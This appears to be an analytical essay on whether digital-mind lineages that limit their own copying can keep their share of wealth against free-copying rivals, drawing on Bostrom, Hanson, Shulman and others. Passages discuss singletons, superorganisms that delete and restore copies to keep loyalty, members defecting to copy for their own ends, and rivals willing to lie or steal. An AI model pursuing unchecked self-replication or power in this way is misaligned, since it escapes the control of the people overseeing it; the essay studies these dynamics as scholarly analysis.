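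Free-copying lineages could use all of these methods too. Backups and overseers could stop their members from developing scruples about how many copies they make, just as they could stop restrained minds from losing theirs. Among humans, restraint has spread mostly through people changing their minds, which fixed values would prevent.

Minds that could keep their values fixed might also choose not to. In the same paper, Assadi describes how digital minds under uncontrolled competition might evolve to be more focused and more committed to their work, either because they enjoyed it more or were more afraid of underperforming. They might also lose mental structures that no longer helped them, as whales lost their feet.

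Writers on AI disagree about whether competition will eventually stop shaping values. Some argue that it will, because a sufficiently capable mind would notice when acting on its values put it at a competitive disadvantage. It could then behave as a more competitive mind would and use the resources it gained to pursue its values later. This works only if the mind can be sure that its later self and its copies will still have those values. Checking takes time and money. A lineage that cares little what its successors value, as long as they are numerous and powerful, can adopt a new mind design without waiting for the tests.

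How much this matters depends on how much checking slows growth. Suppose careless lineages start with 0.1% of the wealth and grow by 20% a year. If checking slows careful lineages to 18% a year, the careless ones need about 410 years to own half. If it slows careful lineages to 10%, the careless ones need about 80 years. Checking is probably the greatest disadvantage when new designs and unclaimed resources appear quickly, because rivals can take them during any delay.

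Carelessness is also a disadvantage, because a lineage gains little from having many successors if they soon stop resembling it. Competition might therefore favour a moderate amount of care over either extreme. Human history gives some support for this. Countries have founded colonies that broke away and still became very influential, and the most powerful societies today are not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. But no human society has been able to compare two minds bit by bit or restore its citizens from backups, so these examples may have little bearing on digital minds.

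Designers might reduce the disadvantage of exact copying by putting a mind's goals in a separate component and leaving that component unchanged while they improve the rest. Today's most capable AIs don't have such a clean division. Even if a future AI did, the same description of its goals might lead to different behaviour once its understanding of the world changed.

### Effect on the premises

Exact copying makes it more likely that copies inherit their lineage's attitude to copying, which is the premise the reply seems to be directed against. It doesn't affect the premises that free copying brings faster growth, that resources are finite and that nobody stops the free copiers.

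The premise that lineages differ would fail only if every founder were restrained, learning could never turn anyone into a free copier, and nobody could add a new lineage. A single developer with one restrained AI design might meet these conditions for a while. To meet them permanently, someone would have to decide which brains people may scan and which AIs they may train, and the restraint would no longer be voluntary.

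Fixed values would do more to weaken forecasts that depend on minds changing after sorting ends. If values stayed fixed, wages could stop falling at Hanson's values limit and never reach subsistence. Bostrom's joyless or unconscious winners would have to be among the founders, because sorting alone could not create them. Restrained lineages would still lose share to the founders most willing to copy, whose descendants, as exact copies, would have no reason to change their minds.

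## Could restrained lineages keep their share by saving and investing?

A lineage can change its behavior without changing its values. Its members may dislike crowding but see that if their lineage grows slowly now, it will have little influence later. They could invest as heavily as any rival while the competition lasts, then live as they please afterwards. If this works, restrained lineages can keep their share of wealth without any law, treaty or world government.

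Most models of selection leave out saving and investing because they treat a type's growth rate as fixed. Vallier (2025) points out that John von Neumann founded both game theory and the theory of self-reproducing machines, but that the two never merged. Players in game theory don't control how many of them there are, and self-reproducing machines don't choose strategies. Vallier calls an agent that both chooses strategies and multiplies a "strategic replicator". Lineages of digital minds would be strategic replicators.

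### Strategy-stealing

Strategy-stealing is the idea that agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy and so can keep their share. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses cannot have a sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could mark any square and then use the same method as if playing second, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

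In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a world in which humans control 99% of resources and AIs that don't share their aims control 1%. He credits Jessica Taylor with an argument that humans can hope to keep their 99%. If humans divide into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AIs do, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AIs.

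The same reasoning applies if free-copying lineages own 1% of all wealth and restrained lineages own the rest. The restrained lineages could split their wealth into 99 equal funds and run each one exactly as the free copiers run theirs, gathering money, hardware and other resources that they could later use for any purpose. Each fund should then do as well as the free copiers' fund, so the restrained lineages should still own 99% at the end. This requires them to be able and willing to do everything the free copiers do.

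### Spending now and spending later

Suppose two lineages each start with 100 and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its return on leisure, so it grows by 9% a year.

| Years | Wealth of the lineage that takes leisure | Wealth of its rival | Share of the lineage that takes leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 237 | 259 | 48% |
| 50 | 7,400 | 11,700 | 39% |
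| 100 | 553,000 | 1.38 million | 29% |
| 200 | 3.1 billion | 19 billion | 14% |

After a century, the lineage that takes leisure is more than 5,000 times richer than at the start, but its share has fallen from half to 29%.

If the lineage postpones its leisure for the whole century, it still owns half. It can then start spending a tenth of its return on leisure, about 13,800 a year instead of 5,500. The leisure it went without would have cost a total of about 61,000, and its higher spending makes up that sum within six years.

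But postponing leisure until a fixed date only delays the decline. Once the lineage begins to spend, its share falls as quickly as it would have at the start. To keep its share for good, it has to put off spending until extra saving no longer gains anyone a larger share. That requires that nobody can claim new resources and that owners are secure in what they hold.

Small differences between investors also matter a great deal in models of financial markets. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) counts an investor as surviving if her part of total consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing, and finds that only one investor survives in the long run. In a growing economy, it is the one who is in effect least averse to risk. A lineage could therefore save as much as its rivals and still lose by investing more cautiously. (By this measure, a lineage that never stopped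 saving wouldn't survive either, because it would never consume anything.)

Such models let growth continue forever, but growth in a finite world has to stop. How much share a lineage loses depends mainly on how much growth is left, not on how many years it takes. On Earth, energy use has room to grow about 5,000-fold. If the rival's wealth grew by the same factor, a lineage that spent a tenth of its return throughout would still have about 30% of the two lineages' combined wealth at the end. If it spent half its return, it would have less than 2%. So a lineage might not need to postpone any spending if its tastes are modest, but if they are expensive, it would lose nearly all its share unless it waited.

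The disadvantage of merely having other aims could be much smaller still. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations begin to settle an empty universe at the same time, one wanting to fill it with happy lives and the other caring only about spreading. Both send out self-copying probes. Each probe has to carry a vast store of astronomical and engineering data, so an instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim might add only a billionth to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days' travel. Because the universe is expanding, most galaxies are permanently out of reach, so this difference has no time to grow into a large one.

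These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that the happier civilisation has the self-control to pass up every star until the race is over. Engineers could probably build that patience into a probe more easily than people could learn it. The probes in this story are machines that carry a plan for later, whereas in an economy of digital minds, the workers who win the race may be the minds whose numbers the lineage wanted to limit.

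### Whether postponed restraint is still restraint

To keep pace with lineages that copy freely, a restrained lineage would have to postpone both its leisure and its restraint, and copy as freely as they do. Postponing leisure would make less difference. If copies return 20% a year and the next best investment returns 5%, spending a tenth of the return from copies on leisure slows a lineage's growth by two percentage points a year, while refusing to make copies slows it by fifteen.

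If every restrained lineage did this, the population would grow as fast and wages would fall as far as if nobody had wanted restraint. The restrained lineages would keep their share, but for the time being no one could claim that their restraint keeps incomes above subsistence.

Ending the campaign would also be difficult. Suppose that by then each copy costs 50 a year to run and earns 55, and that the lineage has put all its wealth into copies. If it stops expanding and lets its members spend everything they earn, each lives on 55, only 10% above subsistence. A member who wants to live on 100 needs another 45 a year. The lineage could raise this by removing nine other members from their hardware and renting out the hardware for 5 a year each. Those nine would presumably object to being erased. Even if they had agreed beforehand to be put into storage, the tenants would be new minds living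 close to subsistence, so the world would be as crowded as before.

A lineage might avoid this by owning hardware from the start and never copying itself. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that most income in a fully automated economy would go to the owners of machines. A lineage of twelve rich members could therefore rent its hardware to minds that copy themselves freely and take a large part of the profit from their work. It would soon be a negligible part of the population, but it could keep its share of the wealth.

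Saving and investing suits a lineage that limits its copying because its members like being rich, but a lineage that objects to crowding on principle would be funding the crowding it wanted to prevent.

Owners also need to earn returns as high as their rivals do. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make wealth ever more unequal, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies. Following the economist Thomas Piketty, they note that rich people tend to save more, but that it matters more that they earn higher returns, which they do because managing wealth is cheaper on a large scale. A small restrained lineage that earned 9% where its larger rivals earned 10% would lose share exactly as the leisured lineage in the table does, even if it took no leisure. It could pool its money with other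 lineages, but then it would have to trust whoever managed the pool, whereas a free-copying lineage can use copies of its most trusted member as managers.

### Bostrom's three doubts about markets

Today's governments see no special need to tax investment to encourage people to enjoy their money. Bostrom asked whether a free market could likewise be left to determine how much digital minds invest and how much they spend on a good life, and he gave three reasons to doubt it.

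**Property may not be secure.** Stronger competitors might rob weaker ones openly, in one coup or many small assaults, or get governments to pass laws that favour them. Bostrom accepted that each side could rob the other, but expected the less productive side to lose more than it took.

A lineage that postpones its spending is as productive as its rivals, so this reason doesn't apply to it during the race. But if it later starts spending its income on comfort while a rival of equal size keeps investing in weapons, it may not stay safe for long. It would have to keep paying for its defence, and the share of its income this took would depend on the cost of defence.

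**Values may drift.** Bostrom noted that if restrained minds occasionally turn into unrestrained ones, at least as many have to turn the other way, or the restrained values will disappear. For example, if members holding 0.1% of a restrained lineage's wealth abandoned its values each year and nobody returned, the members who kept those values would hold 90% of the wealth after a century and 37% after a thousand years.

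Error correction, backups and overseers could reduce the loss. But postponement is itself risky, because members who act for centuries as if only growth mattered may come to believe it. Bostrom thought some minds might survive competition only by losing their inclination to enjoy life or suppressing it forever.

Robin Hanson considers the first outcome likely. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that human values are a mess of habits and desires that served reproduction in the past. A mind that simply knew it wanted descendants would be better at working out how to have them in varied and changing conditions, so with enough further selection, our descendants would want descendants directly. Other aims would fade, because if people who build useful bridges have fewer descendants as a result, there will be fewer such builders in the future.

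Selection can act only on what minds do, though. A lineage that copies itself as eagerly as one that wants nothing else will grow just as fast, even if it plans to stop when the competition ends. Hanson's prediction holds against such a lineage if having a single aim leads to better decisions, or if the competition never ends. A single aim could be an advantage for minds like ours, which often confuse ends with means. It is less clear that a more capable mind would struggle to remember that growth was a means to something else. Hanson allows that maximising reproduction might also maximise some other set of values in some equilibrium, although he thinks such an equilibrium would be hard to maintain.

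Beren (2026) is more hopeful in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. He points out that harsh competition produced human values. Groups whose members help each other beat individuals who fight alone, so affection, friendship and anger at cheats can all be competitive. He expects societies of AIs to develop something similar if, among other conditions, many of them have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the talk denies that competition among advanced AIs would most favour affection, play or democracy, citing the AIs' ability to merge and make copies.

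Even if Beren is right, two free-copying lineages can be loyal friends and excellent trading partners while each makes every profitable copy. His argument gives some reason to expect the winners to be sociable, but almost none to expect them to be restrained.

Beren also explains why plankton, which live in a nearly uniform ocean and compete intensely, haven't all become one perfect species. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. A million copies of one contract lawyer would all share her blind spots, and rivals would learn to exploit them. This could stop any single lineage from taking over, but the lineages that took its place might copy just as freely.

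**Everyone may leave the saving to others.** Bostrom's third doubt concerns people who want a world with happy minds in it, whoever those minds are. Such a world is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million lineages all want it, and each unit of money put into a conservation fund is worth 0.001 to every one of them. Each unit then produces 1,000 units of benefit in total, but the lineage that pays it gets back only 0.001. Left to themselves, none of the lineages would pay, even though each would receive 1,000 units of benefit if they all paid one unit.

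Whether the free-rider problem affects a lineage depends on why it is restrained. A lineage that saves for the comfort of its own future members keeps the benefit of its saving and cannot free-ride on the saving of others. The problem arises for lineages that object to crowding on principle. These lineages also gain the least from renting hardware to lineages that copy freely.

### Advantages that imitation does not remove

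Even with secure property and stable values, some rivals may have advantages that a restrained lineage can't or won't copy.

A rival may be willing to lie, steal or break its promises. Some of the most profitable ways to produce willing workers may also be cruel, such as the torture of uploads that Hanson warned about. A lineage that refuses to use such methods may have to pay more for its workers than a rival that uses them.

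The winning strategy may also produce what a lineage is trying to prevent, most directly in the case of copying. A lineage that objects to minds living at subsistence would see every such copy it makes during the race as a harm, whereas a lineage that copies freely would see only another worker. The restrained lineage might accept that harm if the race is short and the comfortable period afterwards is very long. But it would be taking a large moral risk, because it would certainly create the poor copies and might never reach the better future.

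Rivals may have other advantages, but these matter less here. A careless rival saves time by not checking its successors' values. A rival might also gain from not having to protect fragile biological humans, but a restrained lineage of digital minds can run on the same hardware as its rivals.

Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others. Among humans, the habit of having small families spread largely by example, so persuasion could favour restraint. But Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, observes that fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear and uncertainty, when people look for a simple creed and a strong group. A crowded labour market in which bankrupt minds face erasure might create similar fear and uncertainty.

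Crawford also doubts that people who care about the distant future will end up shaping it. They have more reason than others to avoid drastic steps, because they take large risks more seriously, know how little they can predict, and suspect their own values may be mistaken. A cautious lineage might make a few copies and watch how they fare before making a million. By then, a less reflective rival could own most of the hardware. Crawford argues that someone with only short-term goals can still change the distant future, for instance by shaping institutions for their own benefit.

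He illustrates the risk with a simple model of three groups. Thoughtful people who care about the future start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Most people care only about the near future and spread at a rate of 1. Fanatics, who care about the future but want something terrible, start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The thoughtful group gains on the majority until it makes up just over 20% of the population. It then shrinks because the fanatics, who are also patient but more ruthless, are overtaking everyone.

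Crawford thinks it implausible that any one fanatical group would always spread fastest. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns having a rate of 2, while the other nine have a rate of 0.8. The thoughtful group stays at 1.5, so some rival always has a higher rate. But if these rates are growth factors, the thoughtful group multiplies about 58-fold in ten rounds, while each fanatical group shrinks to about a quarter of its size. A steady lineage could likewise outlast a series of rivals that boom and go bankrupt. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to put probabilities on these growth rates, which counts against confident forecasts of either decline or success.

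### Races that some competitors want

The word "competition" often refers to two different problems. One is a race that leaves every participant worse off than some agreement would. The other arises when a participant has an advantage because of its values and does not want to stop.

Suppose two lineages share a market and each can run either 50 or 100 copies. Each copy costs 50 a year to run and earns 90 if there are 100 copies in total, 75 if there are 150, and 63 if there are 200.

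| | Rival runs 50 copies | Rival runs 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage runs 50 copies | Profit of 2,000 | Profit of 1,250 |
| Lineage runs 100 copies | Profit of 2,500 | Profit of 1,300 |

Whatever its rival does, each lineage makes more money with 100 copies. Both therefore run 100 and make 1,300 each, although each would make 2,000 if both ran 50. The only difficulty is making a deal that both will keep. Arms races have the same structure when each side would rather have a small arsenal and spend the savings on something else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI diplomats could broker agreements that rivals can't reach today because bargaining costs too much or because one side would have to reveal a secret that weakens its position.

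Now suppose one lineage has power-maximising values, which prize growth and resources for their own sake. If it wants as many copies as it can support, it prefers the outcome with 200 copies to the deal, because it has 100 copies instead of 50. The other lineage can't win it over with a share of the higher profits, because the power-maximising lineage would spend the money on more copies. It would accept a payment only if the deal left it with more copies than it could otherwise have had, which is what the restrained lineage wanted to avoid.

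Some agreements might still be possible. A lineage that wants as many copies as possible in the distant future has reason to avoid a war that would destroy hardware. Only a lineage that valued the fight itself, or immediate growth, would refuse every deal. But an agreement to prevent waste would not reduce the crowding.

Imitation also fails against power-maximisers, because they never need to keep anything back. A lineage that wants comfort, or even one that wants to fill the world with paperclips, needs some resources left over to use. A power-maximiser could burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner and count it as a success. The restrained lineage could match it only by destroying the resources it was competing for.

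A fair objection is that this rival was chosen because it is hard to beat. Some conceivable values will beat any given set, but that doesn't mean anyone will hold them. Perhaps few minds would ever want growth for its own sake, and most free copiers would want money and not mind living alongside others. Restrained lineages could bargain with such copiers.

Selection would favour a lineage that came to enjoy making copies, rather than regarding them as a means to wealth, because it would be less tempted to stop early. Even a slight difference would give it an advantage. If even a few such lineages appeared, others could not match them without giving up their own aims, and could not pay them to hold back. The restrained lineages would have to prevent them from arising or limit their growth by force, so restraint would no longer be voluntary.

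## Why would only a singleton be enough?

A government could use this kind of force on behalf of restrained lineages. Bostrom did not think a society could rely on preventing dangerous kinds of mind from arising. The only other way he saw to avoid the outcomes he feared was for the society to change the conditions of competition so that the minds he valued could still thrive somewhere. He did not regard this as helping the weak, because a society's rules partly determine which types are strong.

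Bostrom wanted to protect eudaemonic agents from competitors that had given up leisure or even consciousness. A government could use the same tools to protect lineages that limit their copying. The crudest is to ban whatever gives the competitors their advantage, but this would rule out the most efficient way of doing many tasks. Bostrom preferred to tax the competitors' methods and subsidise the minds he wanted to keep. Firms would still use those methods where they gained most from them, and the government could set the tax high enough for the favoured minds to thrive. He thought the government might also have to ban the most dangerous types of mind.

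Bostrom did not want to eliminate every competitor. Robots that own property but feel nothing might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of resources and still leave them better off, if the robots increased total resources.

Suppose free copiers and restrained lineages each own half of a country's wealth. Without redistribution, the free copiers' wealth grows by 20% a year and the restrained lineages' by 5%. Each year the government takes a sum equal to 7.5% of the free copiers' wealth and gives it to the restrained lineages. Both groups' wealth then grows by 12.5% a year, and each group keeps its half for as long as the policy lasts.

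### Selection between powers

A second hypothetical country starts with the same wealth but has no restrained lineages and no such tax. All of its wealth grows by 20% a year.

| Years | First country's share of the two countries' wealth | Restrained lineages' share within the first country | Restrained lineages' share of the two countries' wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 22% | 50% | 11% |
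| 50 | 3.8% | 50% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 50% | 0.08% |

After a century, the first country is about 130,000 times as rich as it was at the start. But it falls behind because every year it moves money from owners who would have earned 20% on it to owners who earn 5%.

The Price equation can describe this if we treat each country as an individual and the restrained lineages' share of its wealth as the trait. The tax reduces the transmission term to zero, because that share no longer changes inside either country. The covariance term remains, because the country where restrained lineages hold a larger share grows more slowly. This slower growth lowers their overall share from 25% to 24.2% in the first year.

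Bostrom's argument follows the same steps. A local power, such as a country or a bloc, can control how the population inside its borders evolves. If this reduces its output, powers that pursue only output will outperform it. In the long run it becomes marginal, disappears or gives up the policy. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can keep the policy without being outcompeted.

A faster-growing country may soon hold nearly all the wealth. If two countries started with equal wealth, and the first country's economy doubled every two months while the second's doubled every month, the first would have about 1.5% of their combined wealth after a year.

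The argument depends on restraint reducing a power's output. Bostrom excluded policies that also maximise a power's total output, and he assumed that favouring eudaemonic activities would never do so. The more growth a power gives up, the faster it falls behind. If the first country gave up only one percentage point of growth a year instead of seven and a half, it would still have about 40% of the two countries' combined wealth after 50 years. A country that only wanted to keep a fixed number of restrained minds in comfort would spend a shrinking fraction of its income on them as it grew, and might lose hardly any of its share.

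Even an expensive local policy delays the loss. With the tax, the restrained lineages in the example would have 1.9% of the two countries' wealth after 50 years, compared with about 0.04% without it. That difference would be worth having if something else ended the competition by then.

Bostrom noted that even without outside rivals, a singleton would have to regulate its own population, or lineages that grew up inside it might overthrow its constitution. His separate tax codes and bans are meant to prevent this. A singleton might also decide to let everyone copy freely, so its existence would make lasting restraint possible but not guaranteed.

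### Giving up before losing

A government might abolish the tax now if it expects its rival to be 25 times richer in 50 years, and able to spend 25 times as much on weapons. Bostrom pointed out that powers which foresee being outcompeted may cut back on eudaemonic activities before anyone overtakes them. A change that selection would take a long time to produce could therefore come almost at once through one government's decision, without any lineage dying out or any country falling.

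Foresight could also lead governments to negotiate. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) suggests that support for a singleton could grow as people recognised problems that only a singleton could solve, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection might help a singleton to form, while cryptography might make a strongly centralised one harder to form.

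Whether governments negotiate or abandon restraint may depend on how much time they have. In the example with growth rates of 12.5% and 20%, they have decades. But if economies double every month or two, a treaty that took three years to draft would come too late to preserve the slower country's position.

### Local bans and minimum wages

The first digital minds would arrive in a world of separate countries, and some governments would probably try to stop them. In an early application of the same reasoning, Hanson argued that a ban without world government or strong multilateral agreements would only delay uploading. He also argued that the delay would do harm, because computers would keep getting cheaper while the ban lasted. When the first uploads came, they could therefore run faster and copy themselves at lower cost. They would quickly gain experience that later arrivals lacked, and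 copies of the first few dozen might then fill almost every job. He also expected a delayed transition to be more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability.

A country could instead allow copying but set a minimum wage above subsistence. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson agreed that such laws could force wages up but said they could also put the places that passed them at a competitive disadvantage. The further the minimum rose above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it by hiding copies, and governments might need draconian enforcement to stop them.

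Suppose the market wage for a contract lawyer is 55 a year and one country sets a minimum of 70. A client there saves 15 a year for each lawyer it hires abroad, and an upload can work remotely without a visa. A firm that stays in the country and secretly employs a thousand copies at the market wage saves 15,000 a year. If the minimum were 100, it would save 45,000.

Hanson expected the first uploads to flourish in the few places that adopted them quickly, and said these places "would soon dominate the world". He thought an economy of uploads might double every month. At that rate, a place with 0.1% of the world economy could grow to half of it in about ten months, like the free copiers in the fastest of the earlier examples. But a small country would probably have to buy many of its chips from the countries it was overtaking, which would give those countries some leverage while they were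 still larger.

Competition between jurisdictions would not remove every regulation. Hanson told io9 that the most likely rules were those that create an advantage, such as intellectual property laws that encourage innovation and auctions for allocating and pricing city land. A limit on copying might survive if it made its country richer. A limit meant to keep incomes above subsistence would be much less likely to survive, because it makes labour more expensive.

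Hanson makes a similar point about politics today in *Earth a status report*. He writes that because of continued global competition, local action alone seems insufficient for people who want fewer births, and he says the same of conservatives and socialists.

### How much counts as a singleton

These examples show why a limit on copying might have to extend beyond one country. Whether that requires a singleton depends on the definition. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Few institutions could meet this standard. Even a government of the whole Earth would not meet it if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

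Some of Bostrom's examples look much less like a government. One is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. If enough agents accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, others may find it in their own interest to adopt it. The code could then spread to everyone. If it gave enough guidance for the whole world to act towards common goals, Bostrom would call it a singleton.

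A code that limits copying and bars its followers from trading with outsiders might attract even a lineage with power-maximising values, although Joe Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* that others can't coordinate with such agents to prevent a race. The lineage would join if it could grow by 8% a year as a member but only 4% as an outsider. If enough lineages stayed outside to trade with each other and grow by 12%, it would stay out too. The code therefore has to attract most of the world before it can put much pressure on the rest.

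Bostrom also counts some cases of convergence as singletons. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept basically the same values, those values and the people who held them would together form a singleton. If the shared values included restraint in copying, every lineage would limit itself by choice, and Bostrom would still call the result a singleton. Universal voluntary restraint would therefore be one possible remedy for the failure of voluntary restraint, but it would meet his requirement about internal threats only if the lineages could also deal with anyone who later changed their mind.

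The definition of a singleton also covers a case that might otherwise count against the claim. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom imagined a general war for resources. Unlike plants, these competitors could form alliances, so the less efficient side would not necessarily die out, as an ecologist might expect it to. Mind-scanning and control over their own motives might let them commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. Rival coalitions would bid for the support of uncommitted agents, and some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the eventual winner. These agents would be permanently safe because nobody could change sides afterwards.

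A victorious alliance looks like a way for the less efficient side to survive without a singleton. Bostrom replied that such an alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that people could reach the same result with less waste and risk by creating one directly.

Bostrom wrote that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and limiting copying everywhere is one such problem. On the broadest reading, then, the claim that only a singleton could do it is nearly true by definition, because it means roughly that only something able to solve such problems could solve this one. We learn little from it about what kind of institution to build.

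The argument about selection between powers supports a narrower claim that could be false:

*Lineages that pay a price for restraint will keep their share of wealth only if some arrangement limits copying by every power that could otherwise outgrow them, and holds those powers to the limit for as long as they compete.*

The claim that only a singleton would be enough would be wrong if a coalition could preserve the restrained lineages' share while leaving out several capable rivals. It would also be wrong if a country could keep its share through strong defences alone in a world with nothing new to claim. A restrained lineage that only wants to keep what it owns needs less than a singleton, since it can lose share without losing property. Assadi treats world government, strong multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage as different ways to stop competition from determining the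 future, whereas Bostrom's term "singleton" tends to combine them.

The narrower claim does not require a single supreme authority. A treaty organisation could count copies and punish offenders while its members kept their own taxes, land and armies. It might need much wider powers to find hidden computers and stop a strong member from leaving. But the argument about selection doesn't establish that need, which depends on how enforcement works.

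### Superorganisms and restraint within a lineage

A lineage faces a small version of the same problem, because one of its members may start copying herself for her own ends. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes superorganisms, groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which might solve this problem without any authority above them.

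Shulman thought this readiness would make such groups very productive. A lineage could save a worker's state when she is at her best, copy it for each short task, and delete each copy when it finishes. He estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour. The lineage could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Copies concerned with their own survival would rather escape, but members of a superorganism would accept deletion, perhaps because it seemed to them no worse than forgetting an evening, or because they cared more about the cause than about themselves.

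Deleting copies would also keep the lineage's values stable. The lineage could test a saved mind's loyalty by staging situations and inspecting its software. It could then run copies briefly and replace them from the same saved state before their values diverged.

Suppose a superorganism has trained an excellent contract lawyer, and each copy costs 50 a year to run. With 10,000 copies, each earns a wage of 90, and the lineage's annual profit is 400,000. With 40,000 copies, the wage falls to 55 and the profit to 200,000, so the lineage does better with fewer copies. But a member who secretly made 100 more for her own benefit would gain almost 4,000 a year while hardly affecting the wage. If many members did this, most of the lineage's profit would disappear. A software company with a similar problem sues people who copy its products. Members of a superorganism have no private gain to pursue,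 so Shulman argued that they could refrain from excess reproduction without help from the law.

The members in this example hold back for the sake of their lineage, but the lineage itself stops at 10,000 copies because that is most profitable, and it would make more if a new market opened. If a second superorganism trained an equally good lawyer, each might again earn more by expanding, regardless of what the other did, and loyalty within each lineage would not prevent this.

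Superorganisms might even compete more fiercely than other lineages. Shulman expected their higher productivity to let them outbid ordinary uploads for hardware, until uploads that depended on wages could no longer afford to run. He also considered a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies on hardware built with the spoils of war, and might regard the loss as no worse than everyday deletion. A country that banned superorganisms could fall far behind within weeks or months if its rivals' economies doubled every few weeks. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

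#### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that sharing values was as easy or as useful as this. He attributed to Shulman the intuition that a mind's values fit in a small file, which a lineage could install everywhere with very little effort. Hanson replied that a large mind's values may not be separable from everything else in it. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources.

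He also argued that a lineage that always returned to one template would innovate less. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A family that let its copies stay different might therefore outcompete a superorganism.

Hanson thought most of the gains Shulman described could be achieved through property, contracts and trade. An upload could agree before being copied that each copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay. Some selection would still favor minds that accept such terms, but those minds would not need to be devoted to a superorganism. Lineages would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and extending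 those rights to dealings between copies would require little more.

Hanson noted that shared values are strong within a single brain, weaker in families and firms, and weaker still in nations. He accepted that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. But if sharing values became more worthwhile, he expected organisations to grow somewhat larger, not to cover the whole world.

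Beren suggests why digital minds might depart from this pattern. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to rely on a general who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. A digital mind could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If disloyalty limits the size of empires, copying could remove that limit, and Beren thinks the result might be another singleton. But he also expects something like "mind cancer", in which a member of a larger mind begins to reproduce for its own ends.

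If one member of a million-member lineage abandoned restraint and her copies doubled every month, they would match the rest of the lineage in number after about 20 months. A superorganism could probably stop her by replacing every member from a saved state each week, unless she had hidden copies elsewhere, but it would lose a week's learning each time.

#### Within and between lineages

Shulman and Hanson both give reasons to think that a lineage could control its own numbers. Shulman relies on loyalty and Hanson on contracts, and a lineage could combine the two. A contract that forbids a copy to make further copies is imposed restraint, because it needs a court to enforce it. Shulman's method would also work without a court, but it would require frequent deletion and might slow innovation. Nobody has built either kind of lineage, so any comparison of their drawbacks is a guess.

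Hanson's alternative works between lineages only where both sides are subject to the same courts. Two sovereign states can sign a contract to limit copying, but they share no court where one could sue the other for breaking it.

Shulman suggested that superorganisms might also help here. Suppose two hostile states each staff their government with copies from a different lineage. To enforce a treaty, they form inspection teams with members from both lineages. The teams run on an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and both states can check what goes into it. Every inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm, but other messages must be short and public so that nobody can smuggle out military secrets. The inspectors regularly revert to an earlier saved version of themselves, so they forget what they saw. Each state can therefore open its territory to inspection without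 giving the other information useful for an attack.

Hanson's point about innovation is a weaker objection to this proposal than to Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would dominate the economy, because an inspector doesn't have to be the most productive mind. But she must recognise new ways of hiding copies, so the lineages would need to keep updating the template and retest its loyalty each time.

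The scheme makes cheating easier to detect, but it doesn't make a state want the treaty or ensure that anyone punishes violations. An agreement between two lineages also leaves the others free to copy. Shulman thought that similar arrangements could combine many superorganisms into a singleton. If that happened through treaties, they would bind every competing power, as the narrower claim requires, without any lineage having conquered the rest.

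He thought it plausible that emulations would try to form a singleton if they could, because unrestrained competition would push them towards risky experiments on their own minds. But he worried that selection might change the population's values first, and that the singleton would then preserve the new values. He therefore suggested selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, so that those who later formed the singleton would still share many human values.

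### Distance and disobedience

Shulman also warned that emulations might have to form a singleton before they dispersed through space, because forming one afterwards could be infeasible. Beren explains that part of the difficulty is the speed of light, which means a mind that extended to the nearest stars would take years to complete a thought. It would instead have to send successors that could make their own decisions. If it expected them to diverge too far from its values, it might prefer not to send them.

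Bostrom considered this a technical problem. A singleton could give every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require colonisers to pass this desire on to their descendants, and another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

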